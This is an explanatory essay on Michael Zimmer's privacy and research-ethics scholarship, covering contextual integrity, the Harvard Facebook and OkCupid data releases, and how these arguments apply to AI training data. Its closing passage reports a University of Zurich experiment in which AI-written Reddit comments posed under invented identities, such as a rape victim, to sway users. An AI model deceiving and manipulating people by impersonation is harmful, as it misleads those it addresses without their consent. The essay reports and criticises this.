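# Michael Zimmer on data ethics and AI ethics at Marquette University

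## Zimmer's path from internet research ethics to AI ethics

Michael Zimmer studies privacy and research ethics at Marquette University, a Jesuit university in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. He is professor and vice chair of computer science and directs the Center for Data Ethics. His Marquette profile lists five research interests, with privacy first and AI ethics fourth. He is best known for arguing that being able to see information, such as a post on a social network, does not settle whether a stranger may collect it and use it for something else.

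Zimmer first made that argument about academic researchers. It matters to AI because developers have gathered much of the training data for current models by scraping the open web, which means copying content from websites automatically, usually in bulk. Training data is the material from which a model learns its patterns, and generative AI models use large collections of it to learn to produce text, images or other content. Someone who described an illness on a message board ten years ago may have helped to train a commercial product without ever hearing of it. Social scientists scraped websites earlier, on a far smaller scale, and the ethical question they faced looks much the same. Elizabeth Buchanan and Zimmer draw the link in *Internet Research Ethics*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry first published in 2012 and last revised in 2025. They write that internet research "might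 also include" the collection of datasets for training AI, and that disputes over such training have brought new attention to their field.

### From search engines to research ethics

Zimmer came to data and AI ethics from media studies. He took his doctorate at New York University in 2007 under Helen Nissenbaum, who developed the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. His dissertation, *The Quest for the Perfect Search Engine* (Zimmer, 2007), examined Google's ambition to build an engine that would understand exactly what a person means and return exactly what that person wants. He called the project a Faustian bargain. A better engine helps people move freely through information, but building one also makes it possible to collect a great deal of information about them as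 they search. People who may have to answer for what they look up are then less free to look. He compared this to older cases of the same trade-off, including vehicle tracking and the surveillance of library users.

The phrase has lasted. Fifteen years later, in Marquette University's *A conscience amid the data revolution* (2022), Zimmer was still talking about "the Faustian bargain of technology". The examples alongside it had changed: facial recognition that works poorly on darker skin and leads to wrongful accusations, and police statistics that courts misread when they pass sentence. (It is unclear whether Zimmer or the university's writer chose them.)

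After a year as a fellow at Yale Law School, Zimmer worked in the School of Information Studies at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee (UWM) from 2008 to 2019, where he wrote a good deal about library patrons' privacy. His interest in research ethics also dates from 2008. According to UWM's *The Ethics of Big Data*, he took about two days to work out that a supposedly anonymous set of Facebook data described students at Harvard. He criticized fellow academics and wanted them to get informed consent, meaning voluntary agreement from people who know enough about what the researchers will do and the risks. "My intention is not to stop research," he told the university.

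In 2019 he moved across town to Marquette's computer science department as an associate professor, and he became a full professor in 2023. He now had computer scientists as colleagues and taught computing students. His research changed much less, and he kept working with many of the same co-authors, especially Jessica Vitak of the University of Maryland.

### Who counts as a human subject

The background to Zimmer's objections is the US system for protecting people whom researchers study, which grew partly out of scandal. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service tracked untreated syphilis in Black men in rural Alabama, who believed they were getting free health care. In 1979, a national commission issued the Belmont Report, which named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles for research on people. Federal agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule,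 in 1991, and a revised version took effect in July 2018. At each institution, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on people and decides, among other things, whether researchers may go ahead without consent.

A great deal hangs on who counts as a person under study. Leaving aside biological samples, a "human subject" under the Common Rule is a living individual about whom an investigator either

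- obtains information through intervention or interaction with that individual, and uses, studies or analyzes it, or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information.

The definition of "private information" includes information about behavior in a context where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. It also includes information that a person has provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not become public, such as a medical record.

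Suppose a woman writes an open blog about her divorce under her own name, and a researcher copies and analyzes every entry. He never contacts her, so there is no interaction. She published the entries for anyone to read, so she can hardly expect that nobody is looking or that they will stay out of public view. Her writing is therefore not private information. Although her name is on every page, identifiability only matters under the rule if the information is private. She is not a human subject, and the researcher does not need her consent. Buchanan and Zimmer report that most review boards treat open blogs this way, as published text.

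The weak point in this reasoning is the word "reasonably". Buchanan and Zimmer point out that studies have repeatedly found that ordinary users only partly understand who tracks them online. One study found that people in public chatrooms expected privacy that the rooms plainly did not offer. A board can decide that these people should have known better, but that is a judgment about what to expect of internet users, and the regulation offers little guidance on it.

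In 2019, Zimmer and Edward Chapman, then his student at Marquette, surveyed IRBs at 77 US institutions and asked them to classify hypothetical projects. In one, researchers scrape public comments from newspaper websites to predict an election. They don't tell the commenters, they collect user names that might identify people, and they break the newspaper's terms of service. Of the respondents, 28% thought their board would not regard this as human subjects research, 18% expected the board to declare it exempt, 21% expected an expedited review, and 33% expected a full board review. The same project could therefore receive no review at one university and full board review at another. These are predictions about an invented case, and because the case combines several possible concerns, the figures cannot show which of them divided the respondents. Only a quarter of the boards felt prepared to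 evaluate research that relies on big data.

The revised Common Rule required federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" within a year and at least every four years after that. The agencies had not done so even once by the time Buchanan and Zimmer revised their entry in 2025.

### PERVADE and the Association's guidelines

Much of the argument about online research had run on first principles and a handful of notorious cases. Nobody knew very much about what users expected, or what researchers actually did. PERVADE, short for Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research, was an attempt to find out. Zimmer (2017), in *New NSF Grant Project*, announced it that September as a four-year project with $3 million from the National Science Foundation. (In his curriculum vitae Zimmer enters the grant under 2018, but the University of Maryland's *Collaborative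 Research* page, from the institution that led the work, has it running from September 2017 to August 2021.)

Pervasive data is data about people generated by their everyday use of online services and digital devices. Seven investigators from six institutions set out to study it by interviewing and surveying users, computing researchers, regulators such as IRBs, and the companies that run the platforms. One of the seven was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had earlier shown how to re-identify people in a supposedly anonymous set of movie ratings. The questions in PERVADE's *The Project* include how to measure the risk that a dataset poses to the people in it, and how to adapt existing ethical codes to the conditions in which computing researchers work.

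Zimmer led the part about researchers. He told UWM that his team would survey researchers about their privacy beliefs and practices, and review more than 500 data science programs to see whether and how they taught data ethics. He would also read the data management plans that scientists file with the National Science Foundation to see whether the plans mentioned privacy or attempts to remove identities, and whether this varied by discipline.

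This project already touched on AI. In the award abstract, the team listed "ensuring fairness in automated decision-making" among the challenges, along with the risk of unpredictable future uses of data. Training a generative model on old posts is a good example of such a use, though the team did not mention it in the abstract.

Over the same years Zimmer helped to write guidelines for his own field. The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an international scholarly society, had published ethical guidance in 2002 and 2012. It set up a working group for a third version, chaired by Zimmer, Charles Ess, Anja Bechmann and aline shakti franzke. AoIR (2019) announced *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0* as a supplement to the earlier two versions that covers big data research and AI. Ess described the 2002 version as largely pragmatic and the 2012 version as more reflective about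 practices and contexts. He said the third broadened the focus to include every stage of a research project and the safety of the researchers themselves. The four chairs signed the guidelines jointly with the Association, so any passage on AI in them should not be attributed to Zimmer alone. According to AoIR's *Ethics* page, he still chairs the committee, now with Bechmann and Ylva Hård af Segerstad.

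### Did he move to AI?

Zimmer began working on AI before it became the main worry, and he never stopped working on privacy. The dates therefore do not fit well with the idea that he left data ethics for AI ethics.

Zimmer's curriculum vitae lists an invitation-only workshop in 2016 on the social and economic effects of AI, which the White House and New York University organized under the name AI Now. He attended a second AI Now workshop in 2017, and that October he spoke about the initiative in a roundtable at an Association of Internet Researchers conference in Tartu, Estonia. Cath, Zimmer and colleagues (2018) wrote up the discussion in *Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) Roundtable Summary*. In 2020 he joined a panel on algorithmic bias at Notre Dame and won a small grant to study public opinion on AI in public health, which led to a report on focus groups in 2021. In 2022 he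 sat on a panel on the difficulties of reviewing AI research, co-hosted by the federal office responsible for protecting research subjects. Most of this work came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The Tartu talk is the most informative item on the list because there is a written record of its content. Zimmer spent most of it relaying AI Now's concerns: public agencies should not use systems whose workings nobody can inspect, developers should run rigorous trials before release, and the people who build AI are too much alike. He also complained that codes of conduct for AI lacked enforcement. Then he raised a point that he placed outside the scope of AI Now's report. Even if everyone followed all of its recommendations, AI would still need data, and getting that data would still take a degree of surveillance. He concluded that nobody could fully answer the ethical questions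 about AI without studying the ethics of pervasive data collection. Four people signed the write-up, which abridges the talk, so some caution is in order. But this point is the most likely to be Zimmer's own, and it connects AI to the question he had been working on since his dissertation.

Meanwhile, Zimmer continued his privacy research. He and his co-authors published on workplace surveillance during the pandemic (2021 and 2023), smart homes (2023), rental hosts who install smart devices in their properties (2024), and "incidental users", people who find themselves among smart devices that belong to someone else (2025). The two outside grants in his curriculum vitae with AI in their titles total $23,314, while his share of a single 2023 grant on privacy in smart environments was $145,615. None of the peer-reviewed articles he lists has "artificial intelligence" in its title.

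Titles are a crude measure, because several of those articles deal with voice assistants and one with algorithms that predict suicide risk, and most people would call both of these AI. But these articles tend to support the view that he added AI to his older subject rather than replacing it. In them, AI is another technology that collects personal information or runs on it, and the questions are the ones he would have asked about a search engine.

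Marquette University's profile of Zimmer used to call him a "privacy, data, and AI ethics scholar" but now calls him a "privacy and data ethics scholar". In *Biography*, he introduces himself as a scholar of privacy, surveillance and data ethics, and first mentions AI in the next paragraph. In 2026 he won two $5,000 university grants for projects with students, one on what primary care clinicians think of AI and the other on privacy complaints in Airbnb reviews.

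## Why public data is not free for every use

Most of Zimmer's argument about public data comes from two incidents eight years apart. Each time, researchers copied profiles from a social website, released them for others to study, and told critics that people could already see the information.

### The Harvard Facebook profiles

In March 2006, sociologists at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles began downloading the Facebook profiles of an entire first-year college class. Facebook and the college gave permission, but nobody asked the students. The college also gave the researchers the students' e-mail addresses and housing records. Research assistants at the college looked up each of the 1,640 students by hand and saved the 1,446 profiles they could open from their own accounts. The team planned to repeat this every year until the class graduated, and called the project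 "Tastes, Ties, and Time".

The National Science Foundation, which paid for part of the work, expects its grantees to share data, so the team released the first year's files in September 2008. Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, grants that the researchers tried in good faith to protect the students. They replaced names with numbers and removed e-mail addresses and phone numbers. They held back the students' cultural tastes until 2011, because a list of someone's favorites can be distinctive enough to identify them. Anyone who wanted the data had to apply and promise not to identify people. Harvard's IRB had approved the project.

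Zimmer identified the college as Harvard without opening the dataset. He used the team's public remarks and the codebook, a guide to the variables that anyone could download without applying for access. The codebook described a private, coeducational college with 1,640 students in the class of 2009, and the team had elsewhere placed it in New England. A search of a college database left seven candidates. Only Harvard offered the codebook's list of majors, which included Near Eastern Languages and Civilizations. In a recorded talk, Jason Kaufman, who led the project, had also described a way of choosing housemates that matched Harvard's housing lottery. Within a week of Zimmer naming Harvard, the team had stopped approving requests for the data, which was still offline in May 2010.

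Zimmer named the college but did not try to identify any students. Knowing the college could still expose some of them, because the class had exactly one student from Montana, one from Wyoming and one who was Nepali. If a Montana newspaper had run a story about a local girl who got into Harvard, someone with the dataset could have found her row and read her political views and sexual interests. Zimmer describes this as a risk and does not report that it happened.

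Kaufman defended the project in comments on Zimmer's blog. He wrote that the dataset "contains almost no information that isn't on Facebook". He asked whether someone taking notes on passers-by in a public square would need their consent. He also wondered why hackers would want the files when they could get the same information from Facebook.

Zimmer's best reply is that some of this "public" data had probably never been public. Facebook let people show a profile only to their own network, such as Harvard, so a research assistant with a Harvard account could open profiles that were closed to everyone else. The team acknowledged in the codebook that whether a profile counted as public or private depended on what the assistant who downloaded it could see. Zimmer has no count of the students who limited their profiles to the Harvard network.

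### The OkCupid profiles

The second incident involved far less care. Emil Kirkegaard, a graduate student at Aarhus University in Denmark, created an account on the dating site OkCupid and scraped the site between November 2014 and March 2015. He collected usernames, ages, genders, sexual orientations, locations and answers to the site's 2,600 most popular multiple-choice questions. Some of these asked whether people took drugs, had been unfaithful to a spouse or liked being tied up during sex. In 2016 he posted the profiles of nearly 70,000 people online with a draft paper. As far as Zimmer could find, Kirkegaard had not sought ethics approval or consent from OkCupid or its users.

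The file included usernames, which made people easy to identify. Anyone could look up a username on OkCupid and might find a photograph. Kirkegaard had deliberately left the usernames in so that later researchers could add details his scraper had missed, such as height and profile pictures. When someone asked whether he had tried to anonymize the data, he answered, "No. Data is already public." In the draft paper, he wrote that the release "merely presents it in a more useful form". Zimmer (2016), in *Wired Editorial*, called this an "all-too-familiar refrain".

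### What contextual integrity adds

It is easy to feel that something went wrong with the OkCupid release and harder to say what, given that any member could have read the profiles. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers an answer. She describes an information flow by five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
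- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes, such as in confidence, by consent or by legal duty.

Familiar settings have norms about all five, and a flow of information respects privacy when it fits those norms. A patient tells her doctor in confidence that she has depression. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information is the same and she gave it freely, but the recipient and the transmission principle have changed.

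Now suppose a woman says on her OkCupid profile that she once cheated on her husband.

| Parameter | On the dating site | In the released file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | Kirkegaard |
| Recipient | Other members, who might want to date her | Anyone who downloads the file |
| Information type | An answer on her profile | The same answer, in a table with those of nearly 70,000 others |
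| Transmission principle | Members tell each other about themselves in order to meet | No consent, and no link to dating |

*Addressing Conceptual Gaps in Big Data Research Ethics*, Zimmer's 2018 article on the case, uses Nissenbaum's nine-step procedure to get from a comparison like this to a verdict. In the first five steps, the investigator describes the new flow, the setting, the people involved, the transmission principles and the existing norms, and notes where the new practice departs from them. The sixth step is a provisional judgment. A practice raises a red flag if it breaks the setting's norms or if the setting has no developed norms that would support it, and the woman's answer clearly raises one.

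Some norms are bad, and departing from them can be an improvement, so a red flag does not settle whether a practice is wrong. The seventh step is therefore to weigh its moral and political effects, including harm, loss of freedom, unfairness, and shifts in power. For example, her ex-husband or her employer might recognize her username. The eighth step is to consider what those effects mean for the purposes of the setting. A dating site works better when people answer awkward questions honestly, and fewer will if strangers can download the answers. The ninth step is to decide. Zimmer concluded that the release had brought no benefit to OkCupid's users or their community, had damaged what they valued, and could not be justified.

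As Zimmer summarizes it, that verdict depends on the costs and benefits to the people on the site. A defender of open research would also count the value of the findings to everyone else, which the seventh step seems to allow. That would not help Kirkegaard's case much, because he could have studied the answers without publishing the usernames.

Contextual integrity differs from two more familiar ideas of privacy. The first is that privacy is secrecy, so information is private only while it stays hidden, and posting it leaves nothing to protect. Kirkegaard's defense works only on this view. The second is that privacy is control, so each person decides who gets what information about them. The OkCupid release violated privacy under both the control view and contextual integrity, but the two lead to different conclusions in other cases. When a doctor reports an infectious disease to the health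 authorities, as the law requires, the patient loses control of the information, but the report fits the norms of medicine. Zimmer has not always kept these ideas separate. In 2010 he objected that the Harvard students had lost control of their information, and he brought in Nissenbaum only in his conclusion. By 2018 he was judging the OkCupid release by her theory.

### The argument and the objections to it

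Put as a series of steps, the argument runs:

1. Being able to see information is not permission to use it.
2. The setting in which people share information supplies norms about where it may go.
3. Bulk collection sends it to new recipients, for new purposes and under new conditions.
4. Bulk collection therefore needs a justification beyond the fact that the data was visible.

Posting something publicly online is weak evidence that a person agreed to let others use it. Zimmer argues in his 2015 essay *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era* that users often misunderstand who can see their posts, partly because platforms change their settings with little notice. Accepting terms of service that permit such use is not much better evidence of consent. *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers* (Fiesler, Beard and Keegan, 2020) notes that people rarely read these terms and find them hard to understand. In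 an experiment published in 2014, researchers working with Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to study the effect on their mood. Defenders first pointed to Facebook's data policy, which was more than 9,000 words long and mentioned "research" in passing. It later emerged that the policy in force during the experiment had not mentioned research at all.

All this is a strong objection to treating a click as informed consent, but a weaker one to the point about publication, because some people do write for strangers. Zimmer accepts this. In the conclusion of their book *Internet Research Ethics for the Social Age*, he and Katharina Kinder-Kurlanda consider a rule that researchers should never quote tweets. They think it could be paternalistic, since it would ignore the care that some users put into what they say in public and deny them credit as authors. So the first step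 has to mean that visibility matters but does not settle the question.

**Unclear norms.** The second step is more vulnerable because, while dating sites have fairly clear purposes, it is much less obvious what TikTok's norms are or whether its users agree on them. In *I Feel Like All of This Is Already Happening Anyways?*, Lenhart and Shilton (2025) interviewed young adults who use TikTok and had them sort cards about how their data might travel. The participants were surprised to learn that researchers use TikTok data. On the usual reading of contextual integrity, surprise is a sign of a violation. Yet they judged quite confidently which research uses were acceptable, drawing on what they already knew about digital surveillance and its harms, which Lenhart and Shilton call "context import". The participants still had worries specific to research, including what happens to posts that used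 to be public and whether researchers would collect biometric data.

This was a small exploratory study, and Shilton worked with Zimmer as a fellow investigator on PERVADE, the project on pervasive data, so she is not a hostile critic. But the study points to a difficulty for any theory that relies only on expectations. If people judge each new use of their data by the surveillance they are used to, more surveillance will make more uses seem normal, and the theory would end up approving them.

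Contextual integrity has two defenses against this. Existing norms are not final, because the later steps test a practice against freedom, fairness and the purposes of the setting. Where norms are missing, the sixth step puts the burden on whoever wants to do something new. Critics could fairly complain that this hinders innovation. It also means the outcome in unclear cases depends mostly on the moral weighing, where people disagree most.

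Kaufman and Kirkegaard argue that copying a visible profile reveals nothing people could not already find out. Zimmer has several replies, some stronger than others. His point about Harvard accounts is strong, but it applies only where researchers had special access. He also rejects the comparison with a public square. A person on a bench sees whoever walks past and can guess their age, whereas the Harvard team worked from a list of names, covered a whole class year after year, and recorded politics, home states and friendships.

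Gathering scattered facts into one file also makes new inferences possible. Researchers have re-identified people in supposedly anonymous data from ZIP codes, search queries and movie ratings. A copy can also remain after the original is deleted. Kirkegaard wrote that all his data "are or were already publicly available", so the data could include profiles that people had since deleted.

Zimmer's most ambitious reply is that using public data can be wrong even if it causes no harm. He argues that taking someone's information out of the setting she meant it for and collecting it in a database is an affront to her dignity. He contrasts the European approach to data protection, which treats control over personal information as part of a person's dignity, with the American habit of allowing most data use until it does tangible damage. Readers who share the American view will not find this persuasive,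 especially if nobody ever looks at the woman's row. Even without the appeal to dignity, the risks of inference and permanence are enough to show that a bulk copy is different from a visible page.

The Harvard team could have asked the students for consent, since it had their e-mail addresses. But some students would have refused, and the team wanted a complete class. Impracticality was therefore a poor excuse in that case, though even someone who accepts the first three steps may think the conclusion is impossible to follow when a study covers 70,000 strangers.

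The objection is fair for larger collections, but the argument requires researchers to justify their use of the data rather than obtain consent. In the 2015 essay, Zimmer draws on Carpenter and Dittrich's proposal that ethics boards should worry less about whether a project studies "human subjects" and more about whether it could harm people, including people the researcher never contacts. In *IRBs Face Unique Ethics Questions About Big Data Research*, an article for research professionals, he suggests that researchers who take data from a Reddit forum on depression should also report back to that community about how they used it.

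### Who makes the judgment

Zimmer does not think rules can replace this kind of case-by-case weighing. He and Kinder-Kurlanda describe ethical research as deliberating under great uncertainty, and admit that it "often may go wrong". A method without firm rules depends on capable judges. In US universities, IRBs do most of this judging, and the evidence Zimmer cites suggests that many are not ready for it.

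In *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research*, Zimmer and Chapman (2020) found in their survey that boards disagree on whether or how to review research that relies on public online data. Zimmer also told the journalist Gary Evans about a 2017 study of 59 US boards, in which 93% said online data raised ethical issues but only 55% thought their board was well versed in the technical side of collecting it. When boards lack this technical knowledge, Zimmer says, it is "easier to fall back on the publicness of data" than to look into how a platform works and what its users expect.

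This supports his complaint that approval from a review board proves little, as with the Harvard project. It also makes his own approach harder to carry out, because contextual integrity requires more of a board than a rule about public data would.

### What Zimmer accepts in practice

Zimmer does not oppose scraping. He is the last of six authors on a guide for US researchers who want to do it, Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024), in *Web Scraping for Research*. The journal *Big Data & Society* published it in November 2025 as Brown and colleagues (2025). The guide responds to platforms closing their official channels. In 2023 Twitter ended free access for researchers and set prices that put comparable access at about $500,000 a year. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts. (Facebook and later Meta gave Zimmer unrestricted gifts of $100,000 in 2019 and $75,000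 in 2022, according to Zimmer's curriculum vitae.)

Brown and colleagues are more permissive than a reader of the 2010 article might expect. They do not make informed consent a condition of scraping, and they say it may be exceptionally difficult to get, particularly for data about relationships, where one person cannot consent for her friends. They note that a website's ban on scraping does not settle whether scraping it is legal, because courts have declined to enforce some of these bans. They also warn that too much caution would leave academic researchers behind the companies that already scrape for profit.

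In return they ask researchers to

- collect no more than they need, and keep it secure
- consult their IRB "early and often"
- avoid overloading the websites they scrape
- take particular care with children, sensitive topics and vulnerable communities
- consider whether the use is appropriate to the setting the data came from.

The last of these is Zimmer's 2018 argument, and the guide cites him for it. He is one of six people who signed the paper, so it shows what he is willing to endorse but not necessarily what he would emphasize himself.

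The guide also separates pages that anyone can open from pages behind a login, where an account may reveal things meant only for its holder. The legal risk is higher behind a login, and the data is often more sensitive. Both of Zimmer's famous cases involved logins. The Harvard assistants used their own Facebook accounts, and Kirkegaard made an OkCupid profile to get in. Zimmer's argument is therefore strongest for semi-public spaces. It still applies to a page open to the whole web, but its writer had less reason to expect a limited audience, so using its data should be easier for a scraper to justify.

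In *Research Ethics*, a column published in April 2026, Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak discuss breaking a website's terms of service to collect data. They distinguish ethics, the moral principles that guide decisions, from law, the formal rules that institutions enforce. The two usually agree about stealing, but ethics classes still debate the case of someone who steals to feed the poor. By that distinction, breaking a platform's terms is not automatically unethical. Following them is also not enough to make research ethical. Zimmer concluded that the Harvard team had failed the students even though it had Facebook's permission.

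## Applying the argument to data for AI

Buchanan and Zimmer apply the argument about public data to AI in a few paragraphs of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. They write that AI can be fully fair, accountable and transparent only when "data collection is achieved in a fair, ethical, and just manner". They accept that AI developers cannot always control how others gathered the data, but think the usual debates in AI ethics leave this question out.

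Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A bank could train a lending model on stolen records, and the model might still treat every applicant alike. The claim is more plausible if it covers the whole process of making a system, including how its makers treated the people whose data they used.

Buchanan and Zimmer give two examples. Researchers used photographs from dating profiles to build an algorithm that guesses sexual orientation, and others trained face recognition on YouTube videos of transgender people. Anyone could view the material, but the people in it belonged to potentially vulnerable groups and had not consented. Zimmer has also worked on the second case. His curriculum vitae lists a 2020 conference paper with Keyes and Austin about auditing the "HRT-Transgender Database" (HRT is hormone replacement therapy).

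Buchanan and Zimmer cite nothing newer than 2020 in this passage, so they may have written it for their 2021 revision, before ChatGPT. A later passage, on research by companies, must be more recent because it cites work from 2024. There they point out that organizations can now use AI to infer sensitive information they never collected, such as someone's mental health or sexual orientation, from search queries or social media activity. They conclude that even when the data is "public", the intent, the impact and the imbalance of power "often demand a higher ethical standard". Their examples in both passages are systems that classify or identify people, and they do not work out what the standard would require of a company training a chatbot.

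These cases involve three different problems:

- collecting people's words and pictures to train a model
- using a model to infer new facts about people
- using AI on people without their consent.

Any one of them can occur without the others. For example, a model trained only on licensed novels might still guess from a stranger's messages that she is depressed, while a model trained on scraped diaries might do nothing except correct spelling.

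### One post in a training set

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder writes on an open patient forum in 2015 that lithium makes his hands shake. He uses a nickname and mentions that his sister has the same diagnosis. Years later a crawler, a program that copies web pages, saves the thread. An AI developer obtains the copy, adds it to billions of other pages, and trains a model on them by repeatedly adjusting it to better predict the next piece of text. A stranger then asks the resulting chatbot about the side effects of lithium.

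Contextual integrity, the theory Zimmer used to judge the OkCupid release, involves comparing the old and new information flows on five parameters. The subjects are still the man and his sister, who never posted anything. The sender changes from the man to whoever runs the crawler. The recipient changes from forum members and passing readers to the developer, and possibly to everyone who uses the chatbot. The transmission principle also changes, because the man wrote to swap advice with people in his position, and the developer takes his words without telling him, often for a commercial product.

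It is harder to say whether the type of information changes. The post is one patient's report of a symptom, but in the training set it also serves as a sample of ordinary English. If the model learns only that lithium can cause tremor, the stranger receives a medical fact but no information about the man who wrote the post.

Three of the five parameters have clearly changed, which is enough for a red flag under the theory. The moral weighing is much less one-sided than it was for OkCupid, and reasonable people could disagree about the result. The man probably suffers no harm, and the stranger may get a useful answer. But some patients will write less openly if they know that companies collect what they write, and the forum may empty out if people take their questions to a chatbot.

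Whether training is justified would depend partly on the source of the text. Wikipedia's volunteers write under a license that lets others reuse their work, so training on an article is much closer to what they agreed to than training on the man's posts. Training on posts that can only be read after logging in would be harder to justify than training on his.

Zimmer worked through the OkCupid case in this way, but none of the titles in his curriculum vitae points to a similar analysis of a language model. The judgments about the lithium post should not be credited to him. (One title is no help. For a 2026 paper with two students, Mishra and Abrahamson, in press at the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing*, the curriculum vitae repeats the title of his 2025 guide to web scraping word for word, probably by mistake.)

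### Objections to the extension

The claim that models learn patterns and do not keep records is partly true. Kirkegaard's OkCupid file had a row for each person, while a language model has no row for the man with the tremor. But models memorize some of their training text. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, including one person's name and contact details. Models are more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in the data than a post that appears once, so the risk to the man is small.

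The objection also leaves out that the developer had to copy the thread before training on it, and that copy is a record. It may survive after the man deletes his post, someone could steal it, and the developer can train the next model on it. Unlike Kirkegaard, developers often keep their training sets private. That protects the man from curious neighbors but also prevents him from finding out whether his post is included.

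A more serious difficulty for contextual integrity is that a model has no single recipient or purpose. Nissenbaum's five parameters work best for flows that someone can describe, such as a doctor telling an employer about a patient's depression. A developer collecting the forum thread does not know who will use the model or for what.

One answer is to treat collection and each later use as separate flows. A hospital's use of the model to answer patients' questions is then assessed separately from an insurer's use of it to screen applicants. This works well for the later uses. For collection, the recipient is clearly the developer, but the purpose remains open. Buchanan and Zimmer quote Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who ask how anyone could get consent for "perhaps even yet-to-be-determined queries". If missing norms are enough for a red flag, nearly every general-purpose model will get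 one. The verdict will then depend almost entirely on the moral weighing, and the theory will contribute little beyond requiring it.

Scholars other than Zimmer have looked for a firmer standard. In *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?*, Orrù sorts the arguments about reusing public data into three groups, based on consent, on the difference between data and the information someone can extract from it, and on the norms of the setting. For the last group she cites a 2022 paper on privacy in language models by Hannah Brown and colleagues, who concluded that developers should train on text that people explicitly produced for public use. That rule would be easier to apply than a nine-step assessment, and it would probably exclude the lithium post. But it would still leave some people unhappy, because a novelist who writes for the public has not thereby agreed to have the work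 used to train a model.

Buchanan and Zimmer largely concede that nobody can ask millions of people for consent. They say that seeking it "can be impractical", because a company may have collected the data indirectly or may hold identifiers that do not match anyone's contact details. Some later uses are also impossible to foresee when the data is collected.

Orrù finds the same problem in a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Ploug, who argues for a right not to be profiled by AI from publicly available data. People could waive this right by consenting. Orrù asks how people could use such a right when their data is already public and they do not know who is analyzing it. The person who posts also cannot consent for relatives, and in the lithium example the sister's diagnosis went into the training set with her brother's.

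Zimmer's argument survives this objection because it requires a justification for using public data, but not always consent. Some safeguards he has endorsed for academic scraping are easy to apply to AI data, such as taking particular care with children's data and sensitive topics. The rule of collecting no more than necessary is much harder to apply. A sociologist studying elections can say which comments she needs, whereas developers of general-purpose models have usually improved them partly by collecting more text.

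Buchanan and Zimmer say that companies typically put internal research through formal ethical review only when they work with academic institutions. This difference in enforcement does not show that the man on the forum has weaker claims against a company than against a sociologist. University review might not help him much either. If a professor trained a model on the same open thread, an IRB could treat the thread as published text, like the blog about the divorce, and not require consent.

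Some companies have tried reviewing themselves, including Facebook, which set up an internal process with staff training and checkpoints for research proposals after its news feed experiment was criticized. Buchanan and Zimmer call such efforts "important and laudable", but they cite Anna Lauren Hoffmann's complaint that Facebook had revealed little about the values behind the process. They also cite interviews in which people who work on ethics at Silicon Valley companies described conflict between ethical concerns and the business model. The remedies they list are outside audits, enforced transparency about algorithms, and external oversight boards for high-risk projects. Academic publishing provides another check, though only on submitted work. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, now considers research ethics when it reviews papers.

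### Inferring what people did not share

The dating-photo case shows why inference needs separate treatment. To learn to guess sexual orientation, a model needs photos of faces and the orientation of each person shown. Dating profiles supply both, because users say whom they hope to meet. But the finished model can be used on other people, such as a teenager in a school photograph who has told nobody his orientation. Even if every dating-site user had consented, that would not protect him. He may not be in the training data, and a wrong guess could hurt him as badly as a right one.

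Contextual integrity handles inference better than it handles training. An inferred fact is a different type of information from the data behind it, so it needs its own norms. Nissenbaum made this point in a 2019 article about what she called the data food chain, in which analysts derive higher-order facts from simpler data. She asked whether the norms that govern the simpler data are enough for the facts derived from it. Often they are not. For example, a school can reasonably publish a class photograph, but that does not make it reasonable for anyone to publish a list of which pupils are probably gay.

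European lawyers disagree about a similar question. EU data protection law allows processing even sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". According to Orrù, some legal scholars argue that this permission does not cover extracting information the person would not reasonably expect the published data to reveal.

People can welcome an inference in one setting and resent the same sort of inference in another. Orrù describes Samaritans Radar, an app that alerted Twitter users when accounts they had chosen to monitor showed signs of suicidal intent. Its makers withdrew it within days because of widespread criticism. Live for Tomorrow, a similar service in New Zealand, was reportedly widely accepted. One comparison cannot show why the responses differed, but it suggests that people do not object to all inference from public posts. Who receives the alert probably matters, since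 a crisis counselor can offer help, while the people who choose to monitor an account could include a bully or an abusive former partner.

In 2021, Zimmer and Logan, then his student, published a survey of public opinion on a closely related use, algorithms that use public data to predict suicide risk. They drew on contextual integrity to frame the survey around whether people consider this use appropriate to its context. In a 2024 conference talk, Zimmer applied the theory to suicide prediction in clinical care.

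Also in 2021, Zimmer, Zeno Franco of the Medical College of Wisconsin and Praveen Madiraju of Marquette reported on focus groups with four communities about AI in public health responses. The American Association for the Advancement of Science paid for the work. Focus groups are good for learning what worries people and why, but poor for estimating how many people share a worry, because the groups are small and do not represent the wider public.

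Neither project can show what people think about training generative AI. Both came out before ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot that could write an essay or had reason to wonder what text it had been trained on. Both also concern health, where the purpose is fairly definite and many people would see a public benefit. Under contextual integrity, approving one flow of information does not imply approving another with a different recipient and purpose. A woman might accept a clinic using court records to find patients at risk of suicide and still object to a software company using her old posts, or the other way round.

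### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to comment on 1,061 posts there. Some of the accounts had invented identities. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), these identities included a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

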